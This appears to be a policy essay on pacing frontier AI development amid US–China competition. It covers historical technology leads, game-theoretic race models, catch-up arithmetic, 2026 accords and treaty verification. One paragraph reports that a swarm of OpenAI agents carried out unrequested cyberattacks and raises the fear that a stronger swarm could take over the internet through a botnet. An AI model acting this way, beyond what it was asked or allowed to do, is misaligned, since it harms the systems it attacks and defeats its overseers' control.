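Britain tried to protect its lead in textiles by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, sailed to the United States and rebuilt the machines largely from memory. One person could carry most of the necessary knowledge, and the machines were cheap enough for others to build.

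Nuclear weapons spread because a country needs only a small arsenal to deter an attack. Nine countries now have them, but the United States and Russia still have nearly nine-tenths of the warheads. The two have stayed far ahead for more than 70 years while other countries built smaller arsenals. Frontier AI could develop the same way, with many countries able to reach a dangerous level of capability and only two at the top.

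The lead in chipmaking kept changing hands because each generation needed new factories, which gave a determined rival a chance to invest more than the leader. The rising cost of factories also drove firms out, as Sutton's theory predicts. More than 20 companies made the most advanced chips around 2001, and three do now.

ASML's lead has lasted because its machines combine parts from thousands of specialised suppliers, and developing the latest type took about two decades. Its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for the work, and the market is too small for a rival to recover the cost of starting again. Leads in jet engines last for a similar reason. Manufacturers learn to make the hottest parts through decades of practice, and a rival can't learn how by examining a finished engine. Rolls-Royce went bankrupt in 1971 while developing a large engine and survived because the British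 government took it over. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a joint venture between General Electric and the French company Safran.

Rivals caught up quickly when they could get the essential knowledge from a few people, or when a fixed level of performance was enough. Leads lasted when the best product kept improving and rivals needed years of production experience to learn to make it. AI models are more like textile machinery, since rivals can read about the methods, hire the researchers or train on the outputs. The chips that run them are closer to jet engines. The American lead therefore depends heavily on hard-to-copy parts of the supply chain, and two of the most important suppliers, ASML and TSMC, are not American. However, five well-known cases cannot establish a general rule, and the two lasting leads are in physical goods.

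### Leading in use instead

Jeffrey Ding's research suggests that how widely a country uses a technology matters more than any of these leads. Ding compares two explanations for why great powers rise. In the first, a country dominates a new industry and profits while it stays ahead. In the second, which Ding prefers, a country spreads a general-purpose technology across many industries, which raises productivity over decades. Spreading a technology this way requires many ordinary engineers, common standards and close links between universities and companies, all of which a country can have without the best scientists.

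In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead economically by training many mechanical engineers and using standardised machinery throughout its industries. In the 1980s, Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It never did, which Ding attributes to American businesses using computers much more widely.

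If Ding is right, a third country can do well without a frontier model. It could run open-weight models several months old, and the benefits would depend on its workers and companies. The competition between the United States and China would also be harder to judge from test scores, because the country with the second-best models could gain more from AI. Egan's proposal to supply partners with applications fits this view, since it gives them most of the economic benefit without frontier training.

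Ding's cases all took decades and involved technologies that people had to learn to use. AI could spread faster because it can help install and adapt itself. Self-improvement is a more serious objection, because if the best models help build the next ones, the country that leads in invention could pull ahead before the other had time to benefit from wider use. Even then, the leading country would need enough chips to run its AI throughout the economy.

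## What the size of a lead means for safety agreements

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development to leave time for safety work. A country that is far ahead can pace alone for a while and still lead. A country that is only just ahead may seek an agreement for both sides to slow down, or may refuse to slow down at all. Game theorists have modeled this choice as a race and shown how a lead changes the risks each side will take.

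### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

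A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins. Its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

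Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety level to 0.2, which would give it an average payoff of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to compete. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

A leader with no lead therefore takes no precautions, and one whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can take all of them. Halving the enmity lets the leader be twice as careful with the same lead, so better relations between two governments can allow as much extra caution as a longer lead would.

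The table gives the probability of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous throughout the table. More teams can make it safer, however, if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

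Knowing more about where each team stands also tends to make the race more dangerous, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates diplomacy, since any agreement requires each side to know roughly where the other stands. But the teams in this model cannot sign an agreement, so the result applies to countries that watch each other without any limits in place. The model also assumes that the second team learns nothing from the leader, which makes a lead look more secure than it is for a country whose methods spread within months.

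### Later models

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance, and examines what happens when the price of compute changes. When the developers are alike, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because that developer no longer has to fear its rivals. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more cautious than the others often makes disaster more likely. For countries, this suggests that giving the more careful side a small advantage could be worse than giving it none.

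*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up development. It models three companies progressing from AI that automates the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company wants to get there first but bears only part of the extra danger that its speed creates. The companies take 18 months if they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

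The probability of catastrophe is 75% if the companies race and 4.1% under the common rule. Making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the probability only to 53.6%. Most of the gap between racing and the common rule comes from the prize for arriving first. Because of the prize, a racing company accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes about eleven times as much danger as the company would otherwise require. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. The percentages are only as reliable as those inputs, but the model shows why one company's restraint achieves little when its rivals still want the prize.

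Research speed is also hard to limit in the model. If a company halves the share of its compute that goes to research, the same progress takes 22.1 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. By the same formula, stretching that period to 69 months would require cutting the research share from 50% to about 0.06%, which would almost stop research.

Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish more slowly and less completely. Still, the result suggests that a longer lead does not always make caution easier, because companies have little reason to race for a lead that rivals can quickly copy.

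Theorists disagree about whether a large shared danger is enough to stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it is not, because players who fear coming second deploy early however large the disaster could be. A country has little reason to wait alone if a disaster caused by its rival would hurt it just as much. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reach a result between these two. As Gan describes it, two firms race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and slowing down is harder to sustain when each can hide its capabilities.

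### Large leads and near-parity

A large lead makes it easier for the leader to be careful without anyone's permission, but it does less to make the follower careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who fell behind in a short, simplified race made less safe choices. This finding came from exploring the data rather than testing a prediction made beforehand, so it is only suggestive. A follower that is far behind also has little reason to accept a limit on both sides, because the limit would keep it in second place.

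When two countries are nearly level, racing is most dangerous and an agreement would benefit them most. Equal limits are also easier to accept, since neither country has to agree to stay behind permanently. But cheating is also most advantageous then, because a small hidden effort is enough to change who is ahead. Near-parity therefore favours a treaty if each country can verify that the other is complying, but otherwise it favours a race.

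The United States and China are somewhere in between. Most measurements put Chinese models four to eight months behind, but they were taken while the leader was moving at full speed. The lag could be quite different if the leader slowed.

### What would happen if the leader slowed down

A leader that is seven months ahead and halves its speed could stay ahead for 14 months, 28 months or indefinitely, depending on where the follower's progress comes from.

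If the follower's progress is entirely its own, it continues at full speed and gains half a month on the leader every month, so it catches up after 14 months. If half of its pace derives from the leader, through copied methods and distillation, that half slows down with the leader. The follower then moves at three-quarters of its old speed, gains a quarter of a month every month and needs 28 months. In general, where d is the share of the follower's pace that slows with the leader's,

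months until the follower catches up = lead / [(1 − d) × (1 − leader's new speed as a share of the old)]

| Share of the follower's pace that slows with the leader's | Months to catch up if the leader halves its speed | Months to catch up if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 7 |
| 25% | 19 | 9 |
| 50% | 28 | 14 |
| 75% | 56 | 28 |

The last column also shows the total delay the leader can obtain. When the follower catches up after 28 months, a leader at half speed has made 14 months' worth of progress, so it is 14 months behind where it would have been. Stopping completely would have produced the same 14-month delay. A leader can use up its lead quickly or slowly, but the size of the lead and the follower's dependence on the leader determine the total delay. A leader that wants to keep three months of its seven-month lead in reserve can use only four.

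Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. For the United States to gain that much time by acting alone with a seven-month lead, about 40% to 70% of China's pace would have to depend on America's. Nobody has measured this share. Gan's model of the two countries implies a share of one half, because a leader that is six months ahead and stops is caught after a year, but that year was a judgement.

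In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post published on 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question for pacing is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from China's own chips, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States. The derived ones come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in Chinese research.

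If American developers slowed down, only some of those derived sources would shrink. Distillation would yield less because there would be fewer new models to copy, but smuggled chips and researchers who had already returned to China would contribute as much as before. The relevant share in the table is therefore smaller than the share of Chinese progress that comes from America in any form.

tilmanr and Schaeffer pay most attention to distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and American companies can do something about it. Blocking a source of progress has a different effect from letting it slow down. If half of China's pace derived from America and American companies could cut off all of it, a leader at half speed would keep its seven-month lead indefinitely, because both countries would then move at half speed. That is the best case for the United States. Chinese developers would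 probably find substitutes, such as distilling from each other's models, and most of the other sources are harder to block.

The example assumes a leader can simply choose its speed. In Gan's calibration, though, halving the pace of progress at a given level of capability means cutting research compute to a quarter, and the leader would have to keep reducing the share of its compute used for research as its stock of chips grew.

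### Extend the lead, then pace

In January 2026, Amodei argued that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies while moving carefully, with chip controls as one of the means, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. By September he wanted the whole field to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

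Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports to tighten those controls and agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

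Controls and pacing work together in the arithmetic above, because a longer lead allows a longer delay. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would mean to lead, by how much and for how long, and how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The last question is the hardest to answer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves the leader exactly as careful as before.

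The reaction so far has been hostile. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports Chinese criticism of the essay's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. A week later, Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) relayed Chinese experts' view that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who do not both aim to contain China. State media have their own reasons to publish this, but a government that accepted the experts' view would treat an American offer to pace AI development as an attempt to lock in a lead.

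Other critics object to who is proposing the slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He argues that companies should not regulate themselves. Amodei responds in the second essay by calling for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law would meet Karpf's objection better than a voluntary promise, though a rule that froze everyone's position would still benefit the leading company.

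### Pace at home first

tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to pace even if China refuses a deal, an approach that AI Futures Project calls "Domestic-first Plan A". It has a practical advantage, since a single government can make the rules and enforce them. It would also remove a good deal of the pressure to race, because the companies closest to each other are American. Support in the industry is unusually broad. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that major developers backed Amodei's call in September, while policymakers around the world were divided.

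A domestic rule that slowed American AI companies could give the United States 7 to 14 months of extra safety work if up to half of China's pace depends on America's. Once the lead ran out, the government would have to let its companies speed up again, reach an agreement with China or accept that China would take the lead. The rule would therefore be more a way to gain time for negotiation than an alternative to it. It would also weaken the American bargaining position month by month, because a Chinese government that knew the lead was shrinking might prefer to wait.

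### Seek an agreement with China now

Uncertainty about the future lead is a reason to negotiate early. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 range from a threefold to a seventeenfold gap in compute, so neither government can be sure it would be in a stronger bargaining position later. Two sides that don't know who will gain from waiting can more easily agree on equal limits. Under an agreement, the size of the lead would also no longer limit how long the leader could delay, because its rival would be slowing down too.

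The main difficulty is that equal limits would affect the two countries differently. If both halve their speed, China stays second and takes 14 months instead of 7 to match a given American model. China might ask for chips in return for agreeing, which would conflict with the export controls that Amodei wants to keep. American negotiators would have to trust China to stop projects they could not see. Amodei wants coordination only as far as it is possible and takes the problem of checking compliance seriously.

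### Deter by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries could restrain each other without a treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, in the extreme case, with strikes on its data centres. They argue that each country has reason to hold back because such projects are hard to protect.

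Deterrence of this kind needs a line that both sides can recognise. Nuclear powers can usually tell whether a missile has been launched, but AI progress is gradual, and China has not treated the existing US lead as a reason to attack. Each side would also need to know what was happening inside the other's laboratories, and a treaty would require the same information. A mistaken judgement could start a war. The threat would be more credible against a few enormous data centres than against a better training method running on ordinary ones.

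### Decline to pace

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the name AGI Racing for the view that a country, usually the United States, should put speed first, avoid restraining its own developers and try to slow its competitors. Supporters assume that some other country is racing or soon will be. If so, they argue, a pause by the more careful side lets a less careful one build the most powerful systems first and delays the benefits for everyone. Amodei does not hold this view, but he accepts part of the argument and considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

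*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is a poor policy even for a country that cares only about itself, because it pushes the rival to speed up too and the winner gains nothing if it cannot control what it has built. The likely length of a lead further weakens the case for racing. If methods spread within months, the winner's advantage lasts only a few months. If they spread more slowly, the leader is less likely to lose its place and has more room to slow down. Racing makes most sense if a short lead could suddenly become permanent, which would require AI-assisted research to accelerate faster than rivals can copy it.

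### The record of 2026

Governments and companies made many announcements about pacing in the last four months of 2026 but signed very little. The signed document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not mention speed, and predicts that it will not slow the race because each company still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

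The most concrete step between governments came from the September summit at the White House. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote. The channel would help the two governments tell an accident from an attack, but it does not require either to slow down.

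Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without saying what they were, and the Chinese account said that AI should always remain under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

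On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But Kaplan also argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable, so limiting it would push developers towards reinforcement learning. Both companies now think some limit is desirable but disagree about what it should measure.

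Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| Step | Form in December 2026 | Does it limit speed? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed by six companies, voluntary | No |
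| US–China dialogue and incident channel | US announcement after a summit | No |
| "Joint guardrails" from Shenzhen | Spoken statements, no details | No |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's account, in no written statement | No |
| OpenAI's limits on capability | Proposal by company leaders | Yes, if others agree |
| Manchester Compact | British plan for 2027 | Not in the announced aims |

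No government or company had accepted a binding limit on the speed of development.

### What verification would need

Inspectors would have to know where the large stocks of chips are, what their owners use them for and what the resulting models can do, including unreleased ones. Locating the chips is feasible because few companies make advanced chips and most of them go to a small number of buyers. A data centre on the scale of Colossus 2 is impossible to hide. Even 100,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's chips draw about 210 megawatts before cooling, so the site would show up on satellite images and in power grid records.

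Counting chips is harder when their owners do not cooperate. The low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, enough for many frontier training runs. A treaty would have to cover chips that one party does not officially acknowledge having.

Better methods make any fixed limit on compute weaker every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.8-fold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 13,000 in two years, and those chips will draw 27 megawatts. If it falls 16-fold a year, the low end of MIRI's estimate for the most efficient followers, the run will take about 400 chips drawing less than 1 megawatt. To keep up, the treaty would have to lower its limit by about two-thirds a year in the first case and by 94% a year in the second. Methods would probably improve more slowly under a treaty,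 since developers would run fewer experiments, but a fixed limit would still weaken over time.

A country could also respect a limit on training runs and still improve its models by distillation, training them on answers from the other country's models. DeepSeek trained its smaller models on a few billion tokens of answers from R1, too few for an inspector of data centres to notice. A treaty could restrict access to the strongest models, but the companies selling that access would lose revenue.

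Inspectors would also have to tell research from ordinary business. A developer can switch the same chips from serving customers to running experiments, and the two look alike from outside the building. Small violations could matter too. In Gan's model, a company that secretly used 1% of its compute for research, instead of the 0.06% that the common rule implies, would finish in about 46 months instead of 69.

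For this reason Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking any promise to pace. Anthropic has since given six people from METR access like that of its employees. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI made similar agreements with four organisations in November. An international treaty with the same arrangement would need evaluators whom both governments trust inside both countries' laboratories. They would see the trade secrets each side most wants to keep, and in a race without limits, knowing more about a close rival can make both sides less careful. Inspections are therefore safer if the limits take effect at the same time.

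The smaller the lead, the faster inspectors must detect cheating. Suppose both countries agree to halve their speed, but the follower secretly continues at full speed, which would require research that does not depend on the leader. If inspectors need six months to notice, the follower gains three months. A leader that started seven months ahead would still be four months ahead and could respond, but one that started two months ahead would have lost its lead after four months. A country with a longer lead can therefore accept a less thorough agreement, while countries that are nearly level would need inspectors who can detect cheating within weeks.
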